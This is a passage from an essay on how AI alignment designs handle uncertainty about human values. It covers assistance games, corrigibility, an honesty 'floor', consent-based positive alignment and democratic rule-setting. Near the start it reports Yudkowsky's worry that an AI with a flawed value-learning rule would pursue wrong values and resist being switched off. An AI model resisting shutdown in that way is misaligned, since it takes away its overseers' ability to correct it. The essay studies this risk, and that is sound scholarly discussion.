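The objection is aimed at assistance games, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his research centre at Berkeley, CHAI, have developed. In an assistance game, the AI's goal is to maximise a person's utility function, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what she does. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot babysitter due to take the children to the park. The park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door. A robot with a fixed instruction would try to get past her, but one playing an assistance game would conclude that she didn't want the children to go.

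The post argued that asking a machine to learn human values only moves the problem, because someone still has to write the rule for learning them. Russell replied by comparing this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct algorithm is real progress even if nobody could work out the answer in their head. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, but said that a flawed rule would still lead the AI to pursue the wrong values and to resist being switched off just as firmly.

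Russell also said that the AI would let people switch it off. He described an AI that starts with a weak prior spread over many possible utility functions and converges gradually as it learns.

This answers the objection only if the AI's prior gives some probability to people's actual values and their behaviour is informative enough. The AI should then move towards those values and have little left to get wrong by the time it stops deferring. If the prior leaves out those values, or the AI misunderstands how behaviour reflects them, more evidence could make it confident in a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this a serious worry, because even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits many incompatible accounts of what she values.

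Arbital suggests that the AI would need to believe that its reasoning about values will go wrong however carefully it updates. The page compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will be wrong. Some decision theories can represent this situation, but the page doesn't claim that any of them yields a design for a corrigible AI.

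The objection is strongest for descriptive and epistemic uncertainty, where people know or can discover something the system needs. The system's reason to defer ends once it has learned what they could tell it. With intrinsic conflict, people may still have a claim to decide even when nobody has anything left to learn. Ines is entitled to choose how she lives even if a machine could predict every argument she will consider. But that claim is a moral one, and uncertainty alone won't make a system act on it, so designers would have to build it in directly.

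### Fixed limits and open choices

One way to do this is to impose limits that don't depend on what the system concludes about people's values. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a "floor" that requires an AI system to solve people's problems competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, the system should adapt to people's different values, for example on growth versus conservation, where no external test shows that one side is right.

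Kazeev and Phan present this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky's definition of CEV already includes knowing more and thinking better, so they think CEV presupposes accuracy and competence. Their proposal differs from CEV on honesty and lawfulness. For example, patients may take their medicine more reliably if a doctor exaggerates how well it works. A CEV system would tell such lies if it found that people would approve of them after reflection, but Kazeev and Phan's system would not tell them, whatever extrapolated humanity wanted.

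This design handles Vera's case well, because an honest and accurate system would tell her that five-sided fruit is harmless, even if she would rate the system more highly for agreeing with her. In conflicts like Ines's, it would present the reasonable options rather than pretend to have resolved the conflict.

The floor is harder to defend when honesty is one of the conflicting values, as when someone is torn between telling a dying friend the truth and comforting him. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that their floor comes from a particular tradition, but they reply that each part of it has an external test, such as whether a statement matches reality. That test can show whether a comforting statement is true, but not whether truth should come before comfort, so the floor puts honesty first by stipulation. There may be good reasons for this, since people need to be able to trust what a machine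 tells them, but those reasons are also moral ones.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would leave more to a system's users. They want AI to help people flourish, but they worry about systems that quietly steer everyone towards one idea of a good life. They therefore distinguish guidance a person has consented to from goals someone else imposes on her. Some people might choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, and others might choose one that supports their long-term aims.

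This offers a practical answer to whether Petra's free evenings are a mistake. She could authorise an assistant to remind her about her notes on Monday, and withdraw permission if she decided she preferred going out. The assistant would not need a complete theory of her values, though her consent would cover only her own life. It would still have to tell her relevant facts, because she might give permission based on a false belief about the admission rules.

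The table compares how the designs would treat each kind of uncertainty. Some entries extend the proposals to cases that their authors don't discuss.

| Design | Descriptive | Epistemic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman's voting agents | Use credences fixed in advance | Use credences fixed in advance | Compromise between theories, or let the stronger one win |
| Szabo and Modgil's adjusted credences | Could discuss a person's reasons with her | Give less weight to unreliable predictions | Average the theories' scores |
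| Russell's assistance games | Infer values from behaviour | Keep learning while it is useful | Average whatever they can't resolve |
| Kazeev and Phan's floor | Follow considered aims over momentary approval | Tell people the facts | Present reasonable options within fixed limits |
| Laukkonen and colleagues' positive alignment | Let people state their aims and revise them | Support truth-seeking | Let people and communities choose |

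### Questions for a vote

When a decision affects many people, letting each person choose for herself is not enough. If a machine manages the harbour in Ines's town, it has to set one fishing limit for everyone.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) explains why moral uncertainty might be a reason to decide such questions democratically. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and may disagree even about whether there is a correct answer, so we can't justify a rule to the people it binds by showing them that it is correct. Democratic procedures are meant to justify the rule by giving everyone affected a say.

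Another argument for voting is that crowds may be wiser than experts. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and they judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters has about a 98% chance. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will almost always be wrong. Real voters influence one another, so the theorem's conditions rarely hold exactly. Steingrüber and Baum also point out that the theorem assumes there is a right answer, whereas voting was attractive because of doubt about right answers.

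Steingrüber and Baum think a more promising argument for democratic control is that it could prevent some people from illegitimately coercing others through an AI's rules. This argument depends on whether an AI's rules coerce its users, which seems more likely if users have no other AI to turn to. Steingrüber and Baum expect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone, and they call for safeguards against monopolies.

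They divide the work of setting an AI's rules into identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and the public could take different parts. Sotala's distinction suggests one way to split the work on the harbour. Biologists could report whether fish feel pain, and interviews could help townspeople work out what they care about. The town would then vote on how much any pain should count against the fishing families' way of life. If no fact settles that question, the vote does not discover an answer, and the town should be free to vote again.
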